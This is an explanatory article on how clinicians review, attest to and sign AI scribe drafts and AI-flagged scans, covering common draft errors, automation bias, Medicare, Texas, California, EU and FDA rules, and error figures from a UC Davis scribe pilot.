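# Clinician attestation and radiologist sign-off as human control over AI-drafted notes and AI imaging triage

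## How AI drafts notes and flags scans, and what a clinician's signature certifies

Doctors record what they saw and decided in a visit note after an appointment or a radiologist's report after a scan. A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in reading medical images. Each document becomes final when a clinician signs it, and pharmacists, surgeons, insurers and the patient's next doctor then act on it.

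An ambient scribe is AI software that records the conversation in the consulting room and drafts the note. AI imaging triage software searches new scans for signs of an urgent problem, such as bleeding in the brain, and flags the suspicious ones so that a radiologist reads them sooner. In ordinary use, a clinician still finalizes the note, and a radiologist still reads the flagged scan and writes the report. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of how Cleveland Clinic introduced its scribe, describes the output as a draft for the clinician to "review, edit, and sign".

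For both notes and scans, the safeguard is a person who has to notice what a usually correct system got wrong or left out. How well people do this depends a good deal on what information they have when they check, which differs between the two more than one might expect.

### How common the software is

Ambient scribes have spread quickly, though surveys rarely measure their use separately. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28% of US physicians said they use AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. A program that only suggests billing codes would also count. The survey's headline figure of 81% is broader still because it covers awareness of AI as well as use; 72% reported using at least one application. In November Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes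 daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. That figure covers AI of any kind, including tools for searching the medical literature.

Abridge, a company that sells a scribe, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*, and Cleveland Clinic used its scribe in more than 3.5 million patient encounters in the first year. But at Austin Regional Clinic in Texas, only about 126 of roughly 450 clinicians were using a scribe when its physician lead spoke to TechTarget for *Why one clinic lets physicians choose when & how to use ambient AI*. Uptake was lower in Britain in August 2025, when 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners who answered the online survey in *Ambient AI in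 primary care* used a scribe and another 39% intended to adopt one soon. Comparing such percentages is risky because studies define adoption differently, and a doctor who records one visit a month may count the same as one who records every visit.

The available figures for imaging count products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,430 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and its radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of them. These numbers come from GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a peer-reviewed study whose lead author founded the company. The FDA granted 331 of the authorisations in 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reported that 1,376 of the listed devices came through the agency's streamlined 510(k) route. The total has kept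 rising, and Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, put it at over 1,600 in September, when the FDA's *CDRH New* page recorded an update of the list. Triage software makes up only part of the radiology share, and an authorisation does not show that any hospital uses the device.

### One visit through an ambient scribe

In an invented example, a 72-year-old woman comes in with her daughter because her shoulders are stiff and aching. The doctor suspects polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory condition, and asks about blurred vision because a related inflammation of the arteries can cause blindness. The patient answers "uh-uh". The doctor prescribes prednisolone, a steroid, at 15 milligrams a day and tells her to come back at once if her sight changes.

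*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on scribes, divides the process into five steps: recording, transcript, draft, clinician approval, and entry into the patient's record. Errors can start with the recording, which captures only what people say. If a doctor examines a patient's shoulders in silence, the recording won't include what she found.

Speech recognition then turns the recording into text. "Fifteen" can become "fifty", and the sentence still looks sensible because fifty milligrams is also a real dose of prednisolone. O'Kane and colleagues cite a test on dictated orthodontic records in which one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes. They also report that speech recognition often mistranscribes or drops short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". In this visit, that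 would lose the patient's answer about her eyesight.

The software also has to label who is speaking. If the daughter mentions that she had a stomach ulcer last year and the software labels her mother as the speaker, the note records the ulcer as the mother's. That error matters because steroids can harm the stomach. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played four simulated visits to six AI scribes and found that extra speakers and side conversations affected the accuracy of both the transcripts and the notes.

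Next a large language model, a program trained to predict text, turns the transcript into a draft note. Unlike transcription, this step takes judgement, because the model has to select what is clinically relevant. Products differ in what they select, and O'Kane and colleagues report that only 35.8% of statements were consistent across scribes given the same encounter. The draft for the woman with the sore shoulders might contain a hallucination, meaning content that nobody said and that is not in her record, such as "denies jaw pain" when nobody asked about her jaw. It might also contain an omission, such as leaving out the warning about her sight.

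A good transcript does not guarantee a good note. Ha and colleagues found that some AI scribes produced excellent notes from transcripts with minor faults, and that the reverse also happened. Checking only the transcript therefore leaves the note-writing step unreviewed. Five of the six scribes had a note ready about one minute after a 15-minute visit ended.

The doctor then reviews the draft, and the evidence she can check it against depends on the error. She can compare the fifty milligrams with the prescription she entered. Earlier notes may show that the patient never had an ulcer. For the invented jaw question and the missing warning, she has her memory of the visit and, if the product keeps them, the recording and transcript. Retention varies by product, and these records are often deleted. O'Kane and colleagues note that NHS England guidance recommends automatic deletion where appropriate.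 Deletion protects the patient's privacy but also removes the best evidence for checking the note.

The missing warning is the hardest to catch because everything on the screen is correct and reads well. The doctor has to remember what she said and notice that the note leaves it out.

After the clinician approves the note, it goes into the patient's record. If the scribe isn't connected to the record system, the clinician copies and pastes the note, and can paste even an accurate one into the wrong patient's file. The clinician can catch this error by checking the name and date of birth at the top of the file.

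### One CT scan through imaging triage

A second invented patient, a man of 80 who takes blood thinners, falls at home and has a CT scan of his head late in the evening. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive, and triage software analyses a copy for signs of bleeding and computes a score. If the score passes a set threshold, the software flags the scan and moves it up the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist looks through all the images, compares them with any earlier ones and with the reason for the request, dictates a report and signs it.

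Errors can begin with the images, for instance when the patient moved in the scanner. The algorithm can flag a scan that shows no bleeding, which moves that patient ahead in the queue unnecessarily. It can also miss bleeding that is there. Even when it is right about bleeding, the scan may show a tumour, which the algorithm does not look for.

The radiologist is better placed to do nearly all of this than the doctor reviewing a draft note, because the complete images that the algorithm analysed are still available. The radiologist also has the clinical history and does not need to rely on memory of a past encounter.

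The order of the queue is harder to check. When software moves some scans forward, the others wait longer, including any scan with bleeding that the algorithm missed. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a simulation of chest X-rays in which prioritisation cut the average time to a report for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes. In the same simulation, the longest waits could grow unless the designers added safeguards. Even a careful radiologist cannot correct the algorithm's miss until she reaches that scan, and by then some of the harm may have happened.

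Her report covers the whole scan. The algorithm searched for one finding, and when she signs she answers for the tumour too.

### Review, attestation and sign-off

Software and hospital policy can separate reviewing an AI's output from signing the note or report, although people often treat the two as one act. A review is a check of the AI's output against the visit, the record or the images. An attestation is a clinician's explicit statement that a specified review took place. Sign-off is the signature that makes the note or report final and assigns responsibility for it.

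A clinician can review a note, attest to it or sign it without doing the other two. Take the prednisolone draft with the wrong dose. Suppose the doctor checks it against the prescription, corrects fifty milligrams to fifteen and adds the warning about eyesight, but leaves for an emergency before attesting or signing. She has only reviewed the note. Suppose instead that she ticks a box beside "I have reviewed this note for accuracy" without reading the draft, then closes it without signing. She has made a false attestation. Or suppose that at the end of the day she signs twenty unread drafts, including this one, with one click, in a system that requires no statement about review. She has then signed without reviewing or attesting, and the fifty-milligram dose is in the permanent record under her name.

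On its own, the signature certifies that a named clinician accepted the document as final at a certain time and takes responsibility for its content, with whatever legal duties the jurisdiction imposes. It is weak evidence that she checked anything. An attestation adds a claim about checking, which has some value because a person may hesitate to tick a false statement and an investigator can later compare the claim with the logs. But the statement is only as informative as its wording, and "I have reviewed this note" does not show whether she compared the dose with the prescription.

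### What a meaningful review needs

A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the means to find and correct an error, and uses them. The reviewer first needs access to the evidence. As the two patients' cases showed, radiologists usually have it, while doctors who sign visit notes often have only part of it.

Time also limits review. In simulation studies that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or an hour and a half a day at twenty visits. Hospitals buy AI scribes largely to save time, and each minute of review reduces that saving. A clinic that fills the saved time with more appointments takes away the time its doctors could have used to check the drafts.

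Besides medical knowledge, the reviewer needs to know where the particular product tends to fail. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. A radiologist who knows this will look more closely at a blurred scan. But in the American Medical Association's survey, 27% of doctors had received no AI training from any source.

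A doctor can edit her own note, and *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that the radiologist must keep the final power to override the software. The authority to make corrections is less certain when the work passes to somebody else. An assistant who tidies drafts before the doctor sees them may spot a wrong dose but have no permission to change it. If the assistant can only send a message that the doctor reads next week, the error stays in the note.

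The last condition is that the AI's answer should not already have fixed the reviewer's judgement. When triage software moves a scan to the top of the list and attaches an alert, a trainee loses the chance to look at it first without a prompt, according to the same review. Her task becomes confirming or rejecting a suggestion rather than searching. The doctor with the draft note has an advantage because she was in the room and formed her own view before the software wrote anything. That advantage fades by evening, when she has twenty visits to keep apart and the draft is the most vivid account of each.

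More automation would further reduce what the reviewer sees. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, 2025) recounts a forecast in three stages. In the first, people lead documentation with the help of tools. In the second, a mixed stage where Leung and her co-editors place health care now, AI turns conversations into summaries. In the third, systems handle documentation themselves and involve people only for exceptions. A clinician would then see only the cases that the software had identified as doubtful, and would miss any error that the software had made with high confidence.

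### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Even with all of this in place, a reviewer can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a wrong machine output or to miss what the machine did not flag. A radiologist may see a flag on a bright speck of harmless calcium and report it as a small bleed. When there is no flag, he may miss a thin layer of blood that he would have caught reading the scan unassisted. The same errors occur with notes, when a doctor accepts the wrong dose of "fifty milligrams" because it is in the draft, or forgets the warning about eyesight because the draft omits it.

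Writers define "automation bias" differently. Knowable Magazine uses it for trusting a machine's results too much, and uses "automation complacency" for trusting the machine when it misses something. A wider sense of "automation bias" that covers both suits this subject better, because a clinician who signs a document is responsible for what it leaves out as much as for what it contains.

According to Kottler, the AI changes the radiologist's level of suspicion without the radiologist realising it. Effort alone therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a radiologist can go through every image slowly and still look less hard at the places where the software found nothing. Good writing may have a similar effect in notes. O'Kane and colleagues argue that a fluent draft containing a serious error may receive less scrutiny than a rough one, which would mean that the risk grows as the products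 improve.

Rubber-stamping, unlike automation bias, means signing without a review that could have found an error. A doctor who signs twenty drafts with one click is rubber-stamping, though she may not trust the AI scribe. If a radiologist spends ten minutes on a scan and misses a thin bleed because no flag appeared, he shows automation bias but has not rubber-stamped the scan.

More time, or a rule against signing in bulk, could help the doctor but might do little for the radiologist. A system log can show that a note was open for only two seconds before the doctor signed it, but a biased reading leaves the same log entries as a careful one.

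Jacob Childers, the physician lead at the Texas clinic, told TechTarget that clinicians build trust that the scribe will capture what they need, so that "you don't have to worry about it". He was talking about attention to the patient during the visit, which is a real benefit, but that confidence probably carries over to the review of the note after the patient leaves.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

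How often a reviewer encounters an error depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of scans with the finding that the software flags. Specificity is the share of scans without the finding that it leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of all scans that have the finding. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 head scans, assuming 5% prevalence, 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

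| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The software catches 45 of the 50 bleeds, but 95 of its 140 flags, about two in three, are false alarms. Scans without bleeding outnumber scans with it nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If the prevalence of bleeding fell to 1% and the software performed the same, it would raise 108 flags, of which nine would be correct. A hospital that scans mostly low-risk patients will therefore see a higher share of false alarms than one that scans severe injuries, even with the same software.

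False alarms reduce trust in the software. Kottler describes the opposite of automation bias, in which a radiologist sees the software make a silly mistake and begins to dismiss even its correct flags. Unflagged scans increase trust, because the software is usually right about them. It missed bleeds in five of 860, or one in 172. A radiologist who reads these scans will almost always find no bleed, so she learns not to expect the ones the software missed.

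Kottler proposes watching how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If the software is 95% accurate and a radiologist accepts 99 of 100 results, someone should talk to that radiologist, who must have accepted at least four wrong answers. The check is sensible and easy to run, but overall agreement rates can't distinguish a perfect reader from one who rejects every false alarm and never catches a bleed the software missed. In the table, the perfect reader would agree with the software on 900 of the 1,000 scans and the other reader on 905. Counting unflagged scans separately helps only a little, because the perfect reader would agree on 99.4% of them and the other on 100%.

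## What the law asks of the clinician who signs

Regulators had to decide what counts as checking someone else's work long before AI began drafting clinical notes. In American teaching hospitals, trainees write many of the notes and read many of the scans, and a senior doctor signs and bills for the result. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, pays many of those bills. Its rules on what the senior doctor must add to a signature are the nearest thing to a precedent for AI drafts. On one point, they are stricter than the newer laws written for AI.

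### When a resident reads the scan

Suppose a resident, a doctor in specialist training, reads the head scan of the 80-year-old man who fell, writes "no bleeding" and signs. Medicare pays the fee for interpreting the scan if a physician other than a resident performed or reviewed the interpretation (42 CFR 415.180).

Under the Medicare claims manual, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) assumes that the teaching physician read the scan himself if his is the only signature on the report. If a resident prepared and signed the report, the teaching physician must state that he personally reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation, and that he agrees with the interpretation or has edited the findings. Medicare does not pay if he only countersigns.

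The requirement to look at the image matters most, because a supervisor who reads only the resident's text can correct a contradiction or a typing error but cannot find a bleed that the resident missed.

The only remaining proof of review is one sentence in the report. The rule sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the teaching physician to state which images he opened, so he could scroll through the scan for five seconds and write the same sentence he would have written after ten minutes. CMS also lets him insert the sentence with a macro, a command that adds ready-made text, provided he does so personally in a password-protected system. A five-second glance therefore formally satisfies the rule, though one could well argue that the sentence is false.

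Medicare enforces this rule by withholding payment. In *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), CMS told the contractors that process Medicare claims to keep refusing payment for bare countersignatures. Whoever submits the bill also adds the code GC to certify that the teaching physician met the requirements. A contractor who finds only a countersignature can refuse the fee without showing that the radiologist was careless or that the patient was harmed. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it also means that a doctor who has the right sentence saved as a macro is unlikely to be refused payment.

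The rule now has a weaker legal basis. An earlier version of the regulation required documentation that the physician had personally performed the interpretation or reviewed it with the resident. The current text, which dates from December 2020, leaves that paragraph blank. It still requires documentation outside metropolitan areas, where a teaching physician may supervise by live video and the record must show the extent of the physician's participation. In other cases, the duty to state what the physician reviewed comes from the manual, which CMS can change more easily than a regulation.

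The rule also doesn't automatically cover AI drafts, because the duty to state what was reviewed arises when a resident signs, and software doesn't sign. If software had drafted "no bleeding" for the man who fell, the report would carry only the radiologist's signature. Under the manual's wording, CMS would then assume that the radiologist had interpreted the scan personally and would not require a statement of review. CMS wrote the rule for trainees and may later treat AI drafts differently.

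### When a resident writes the note

For visit notes, CMS's 2011 instruction required teaching physicians to document personally that they had performed the visit or been present for its key parts, and that they had taken part in managing the patient. CMS listed entries it would not accept, including "Seen and agree," "Rounded, Reviewed, Agree" and a signature alone. CMS explained that such entries left no way to determine whether the teaching physician had been present, evaluated the patient or been involved in the plan.

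Some of the entries that CMS accepted are good evidence of a review, because a doctor who had never examined the patient would have had to invent the findings. In one, the teaching physician agrees with the resident's note except that the heart murmur is louder, and orders an ultrasound of the heart. In another, the physician finds the patient's legs weaker than the resident recorded and orders a scan of the spine that day.

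Other acceptable entries were formulaic, such as a statement that the teaching physician saw the patient with the resident and agreed with the findings and plan. Such a statement takes a few seconds longer to type than "Seen and agree" and can be just as untrue, but it commits the doctor to a specific claim that a nurse or the patient could contradict.

CMS has since relaxed these requirements. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *CMS issues clarification for teaching physicians billing E/M services* (2019) reported a change to the manual's language in May of that year. Under the later manual, notes by residents or nurses can show that the teaching physician was present, and the section on visits no longer lists rejected phrases. Cutting duplicate paperwork was reasonable, since retyping a correct note does nothing for the patient. But the change also removed some of the evidence that a second person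 had thought about the case.

Under the rules for students' notes, a teaching physician who bills for a visit must personally perform or repeat the physical examination and the medical decision-making, but may keep the student's text instead of rewriting it. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) instructs the physician to "review and verify" the student's entry, and explains the phrase in brackets as "sign and date". A physician who takes that explanation literally can verify a note without reading it.

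Another safeguard assumes that boilerplate is easy to recognize. CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024) treats a note as insufficient if the resident and the teaching physician both used only macros; one of them must add patient-specific information. When people wrote all the notes, such detail was a fair sign that one of them had paid attention, but an ambient scribe adds it automatically. The draft for the woman with sore shoulders mentions her symptoms, her daughter and a dose of prednisolone before the doctor reads it, so an auditor can't tell from patient-specific text whether the doctor reviewed the note.

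Medicare makes an exception for certain primary care training clinics, where residents handle simpler visits alone and the teaching physician can bill without having been in the room. This exception may be the most useful part of the Medicare rules for AI. CMS limits the teaching physician to four residents at a time and requires him to be immediately available, with no other responsibilities, while they work. During each visit or immediately afterwards, he must review the patient's history, the resident's examination findings, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. If the resident has less than six months of training, he must still be present for the key parts of the visit.

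These conditions set the reviewer's workload, the timing of the review and what it covers. An investigator can check the first two from a rota. If the teaching physician was running his own clinic that afternoon, he broke the rule, whatever he wrote in the notes. The Medicare signature rules place no similar limit on how many AI drafts a doctor may sign or how long she may wait to read them.

### What a hospital signature has to show

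Hospitals that take part in Medicare must also meet federal standards for their records. Under eCFR's *42 CFR 482.24*, every entry must be legible, complete, dated and timed, and the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service must authenticate it in writing or electronically. CMS (2009) issued much the same wording to hospital inspectors. Section 482.26 requires the radiologist or other practitioner who performs a radiology service to sign the report of the interpretation, and it requires the hospital to keep the reports and images for at least five years.

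Keeping the images does more than the signature to let others check the radiologist's review. If the man who fell turns out to have had a bleed, another radiologist can open the same scan years later and judge whether the bleed was visible. Section 482.24 has no similar requirement to keep the recording of a visit, which the clinic may have deleted by then.

Inspectors look at the finished record. *A-0454*, an unofficial copy of their procedures, directs them to sample open and closed records and check that entries are legible and contain enough information to support the diagnosis and justify the care. An inspector who follows these instructions checks whether the note is complete but has no recording to compare it with, so the invented line "denies jaw pain" would make the note for the woman with sore shoulders look more thorough.

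CMS added AI to its payment guidance on signatures in 2025. According to *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* (2025), a notice from the aged-care provider association LeadingAge, a clinician must sign to authenticate any record transcribed by another party, now expressly including AI and dictation software. Medicare may deny the claim if the signature is missing. ACHC's *Signature Requirements* likewise lists artificial intelligence among the additions to the guidance. CMS also restated that a clinician may use a physical rubber stamp only if a disability prevents a handwritten signature, but this restriction does not address signing an unread draft electronically.

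Much of this extends the treatment of human scribes, who sit in on visits and type the notes. Noridian's *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, guidance from one of Medicare's contractors, says the scribe need not sign or date the note because the treating clinician's signature is what counts. But a human scribe can later recall what the doctor said, which an AI scribe cannot do once the clinic has deleted the recording.

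Noridian also expects electronic records to preserve the original content of any amended entry, along with the change, its date and its author. That should cover corrections to a signed note, but probably not changes to an unsigned draft, which is not yet an entry in the record. If the doctor corrects fifty milligrams to fifteen before signing, the product and the hospital's settings determine whether anyone can later see the correction.

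A clinician can meet these signature requirements after glancing at the draft for five seconds, or without opening it. Signing something untrue may still breach a professional duty, but an investigator would need evidence beyond the signature to show the breach.

### Texas and the duty to review

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, makes review a legal duty. A health care practitioner may use AI "for diagnostic purposes" only if she acts within the scope of her licence, no other law prohibits that use, and she reviews all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the medical records standards of the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. She must also tell her patients that she uses AI.

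It isn't clear that this covers an ordinary ambient scribe. Diagnostic purposes include recommending a diagnosis or a course of treatment based on the patient's record. Imaging software that checks for bleeding fits that description fairly well. A scribe that writes down "polymyalgia rheumatica" because the doctor said it has not recommended anything. If the product also suggests diagnoses that the doctor didn't mention, she is using AI for diagnostic purposes, and the duty to review "all records" created with AI could extend to the whole note.

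The legislative papers make the boundary harder to draw. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) summarizes the final bill as permitting AI "for diagnostic or other purposes", which would easily include a scribe, but the words "or other" do not appear in the enacted section. According to the accompanying statement of intent, AI "should not replace the role of the physician with regard to medical records", so the bill's sponsor seems to have had documentation in mind. However, a court would start from the enacted text, and a doctor who uses a plain scribe has a respectable argument that the duty doesn't apply to her.

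Even for records that the law clearly covers, what it requires depends on the board's standards. The board can make rules under the act, but the legislature told the agencies to adopt them only "as necessary" and set no deadline for standards on AI. *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* (Pierce, 2025), an article for the state's medical association last updated in February 2026, tells physicians to follow medical records standards and mentions none specific to AI. It is uncertain whether the board has issued any since. Without AI-specific standards, doctors have to apply general ones for medical records, which usually concern what a record contains more than how somebody checked it.

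The act does not require a practitioner to attest to anything, keep the original draft or log what she compared it with, so it creates no proof of review. A five-second glance would break the law only if the board's standards, or an expert applying them, required more. The statute uses the same words for a two-line record, where five seconds might be enough, and for the scan of a man on blood thinners, where it plainly would not be.

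The Texas Legislature requires the state's health commission or the relevant licensing agency to investigate any credible allegation of a violation. An agency can suspend or revoke a licence after three or more violations, and the attorney general can seek a court order or civil penalties. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing or intentional one. Pierce gives a range of $5,000 to $250,000, but the $250,000 penalty is for a practitioner or organisation that knowingly used protected health information for financial gain, not for a doctor who skims a draft.

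The difficulty comes earlier, when someone first has to make a credible allegation. Patients know whether a clinic notified them about AI, but they don't see whether the doctor read the draft. If a patient finds a wrong dose in her record, the error alone doesn't prove that the doctor failed to review the note, because careful reviewers also miss things.

### California and messages to patients

California's AB 3030, in effect since January 2025, gives clinicians a reason to review what AI drafts. When a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a communication to a patient about clinical matters, the communication must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human being. These are not required if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the communication. The law does not cover messages about appointments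 and bills.

The after-visit summary that many scribes also draft is a message to the patient, unlike a visit note that stays in the record. If the summary for the woman with sore shoulders tells her to take fifty milligrams of prednisolone, the clinic can send it with a label saying that AI wrote it, or a nurse can read and review it and send it without the label.

The exemption is sensible when the review is real, because a professional's check replaces the warning to the patient. When the nurse only clicks "approve", the patient gets neither, and the unlabelled summary gives the patient less reason to question the dose. The exemption therefore leaves the risk of a poor review with the patient, who is least able to detect one.

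AB 3030 does not require a record of who read the message or what they compared it with. The provider does have to have "read and reviewed" the text, which is slightly more than signing it. People read roughly four words a second, so in five seconds a provider could read about twenty words, enough for a message that a blood test was normal but only a small part of a one-page summary. The state's medical boards can discipline doctors who break the law, and licensing authorities can act against clinics and hospitals. To win a disputed case, they would probably need the software's access logs, which the law does not require anyone to keep.

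### Europe and oversight by design

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the first duty on the software's maker, who must design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (Article 14). The act as adopted treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs outside certification, as much imaging software does. An AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises may not be a medical device, in which case Article 14 would not apply to it on that ground.

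The article is unusually specific about what an overseer must be able to do. The system must let her understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. It must also let her disregard or reverse that output, or stop the system, and help her remain aware of automation bias, which the act mentions by name. A maker of triage software might respond by showing which part of the scan triggered a flag and stating plainly that an unflagged scan may still contain a bleed.

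Awareness of the bias is a weak remedy, though, because the bias goes unnoticed, as Kottler observed. A radiologist who knows about it in general may still not recognise it when reading a particular scan. A maker could satisfy this part of the article with a warning and a training slide.

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The hospital must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, where it controls them. These logs can record what the software found and when, but they don't have to record what the radiologist looked at afterwards. National regulators enforce these duties, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

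A five-second glance at one scan would not in itself breach Article 14, which concerns whether the system's design makes oversight possible. If a hospital scheduled so many scans that radiologists had only five seconds for each, a regulator could argue that the hospital had failed to give its overseers the support Article 26 requires. That argument is untested because the high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices, and amendments in 2026 postponed the date when they will.

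Another part of Article 14 sets out a review procedure for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The act has no similar requirement for a scan that software has marked as normal.

### The FDA and the basis of a recommendation

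In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from FDA regulation as a device. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must, among other conditions, let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient. The FDA's 2026 guidance explains how the agency applies these conditions.

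One of the other conditions rules out software that analyses medical images, so imaging triage remains a device under separate FDA rules, however well its output is explained. A scribe that only records what people said also falls mostly outside this question. The test matters when the scribe offers advice, such as fifteen milligrams of prednisolone for the woman's shoulders. The doctor would then need to see which facts about the patient the software used and what medical evidence supports the dose.

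The duty falls on the company, which shows compliance through the product's design and labelling. If the clinician cannot review the basis of a recommendation, the company loses the exclusion and the FDA can regulate the product as a device. The test covers only whether the clinician is able to review that basis, so she cannot breach it, and the software would still qualify if she accepted every recommendation after a five-second glance.

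The idea behind the test is still good, because it lets a regulator check access to evidence before anyone uses the product. Applied to visit notes, the test would favour scribes that link each sentence of the draft to the moment in the recording that supports it. But the exclusion gives companies no reason to build these links into a plain scribe, and the links wouldn't reveal a warning that the draft left out.

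### Whether a vague duty can work

Most of these rules let the clinician decide how closely to review, and there is a serious case for this. A repeat prescription needs less checking than a first visit for suspected cancer. A law requiring two minutes per note would waste time on the prescription and allow too little for the cancer visit, and doctors could comply by leaving the note open without reading it. Products also change faster than statutes. Texas law refers to the medical board's standards, which lets doctors decide what competent review means and revise it. If a patient is harmed, a court hearing a malpractice case can ask expert witnesses what competent review means.

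Medicare's experience gives this argument some support. Once CMS had published acceptable sentences, hospitals could save them as macros, and doctors could easily satisfy the rule by inserting the right words. A doctor probably has to think a little to write her own statement, but inserting a saved one with a click is more like signing a second time.

The argument is much weaker on proof. If a required review leaves no record, the duty to review can be enforced only when something goes visibly wrong, and even then the investigator has little besides the signature and the doctor's memory. Errors that nobody notices, including many omissions, are never investigated. A patient whose note lacks the warning about her eyesight, for example, has no reason to complain until she loses some of her sight. Such a rule also doesn't protect a careful doctor, since she can't show that she did more than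 the colleague who signed twenty drafts with one click.

A law can require independent judgement without giving outsiders a way to check it. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes an Arizona law on insurers. Before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. That is a fair description of what a reviewer should do, and a better one than "reviews all records", but an outsider who sees only the director's approval still can't tell whether the judgement was independent.

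A regulator can set exact requirements for the conditions of review and the evidence kept without dictating medical judgement. CMS, for example, capped the number of residents a teaching physician may supervise and barred the physician from other duties during that time. A comparable rule for AI drafts could require the hospital to keep the original draft for a period, log which evidence the clinician opened, and limit how long a draft may wait for review. Ontario's proposed attestation would add a statement by the clinician that could be compared with that log.

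Medicare also polices a kind of statement that is easy to make. In some teaching hospitals, a surgeon who assists at an operation can receive a fee by certifying that no qualified resident was available. A single certificate is nearly impossible to disprove from paperwork alone. CMS has its contractors keep the certificates for four years, investigate when residents are always reported as unavailable, and recover the money if the claims prove unsupported. A medical board could review attestations for AI drafts in the same way, starting with doctors who attest to carefully reviewing twenty drafts within one minute.

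## Errors and edits in AI-drafted notes at UC Davis

A medical board auditing attestations would need to know how often AI drafts contain errors worth catching and what doctors usually change before they sign. UC Davis Health, an academic medical centre in northern California, collected figures on both when it piloted an ambient scribe in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with the software. About three-quarters of the physicians worked in family practice or internal medicine. The number of notes per physician ranged from 10 to 809.

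### Errors the doctors found in their own drafts

The hospital asked each doctor to rate 20 drafts from their own visits, ten on each of two days. Most rated fewer, despite reminders, and together they rated 356 drafts, or 4.7% of the total. Doctors checked each draft for hallucinations, omissions, accidental inclusions and bias. An omission was anything the doctor would have included if she had written the note herself. An accidental inclusion was something that came up in the visit but was recorded incorrectly or attributed to the wrong person by the scribe. Bias meant wording or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group. Doctors also rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

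| Error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious. The numbers are small, so this difference could be due to chance.

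Examples show what the scores mean. One error with a score of 1 was an irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer. At 2, a draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. At 3, one draft wrongly recorded that the patient took methadone, and another added an instruction to increase a dose if symptoms improved, which contradicted the plan. The errors at 4 included a directive to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed, and a false record of diabetes. Another draft at that level left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, which a later doctor would want to know about. At 5, one draft included a wrong instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and another omitted a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

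These scores are subjective. The false diabetes got a 4 and the false methadone a 3, and another doctor could easily have reversed them.

Taylor and colleagues also combined the ratings into a quality score from 0 to 4, but the score is a poor indicator of serious errors. Each kind of error can lower the score by at most one point, so an otherwise perfect draft with the wrong metformin instruction would still score 3. The median score was 4, and only 11 drafts scored below 3, fewer than the 19 that contained a serious error.

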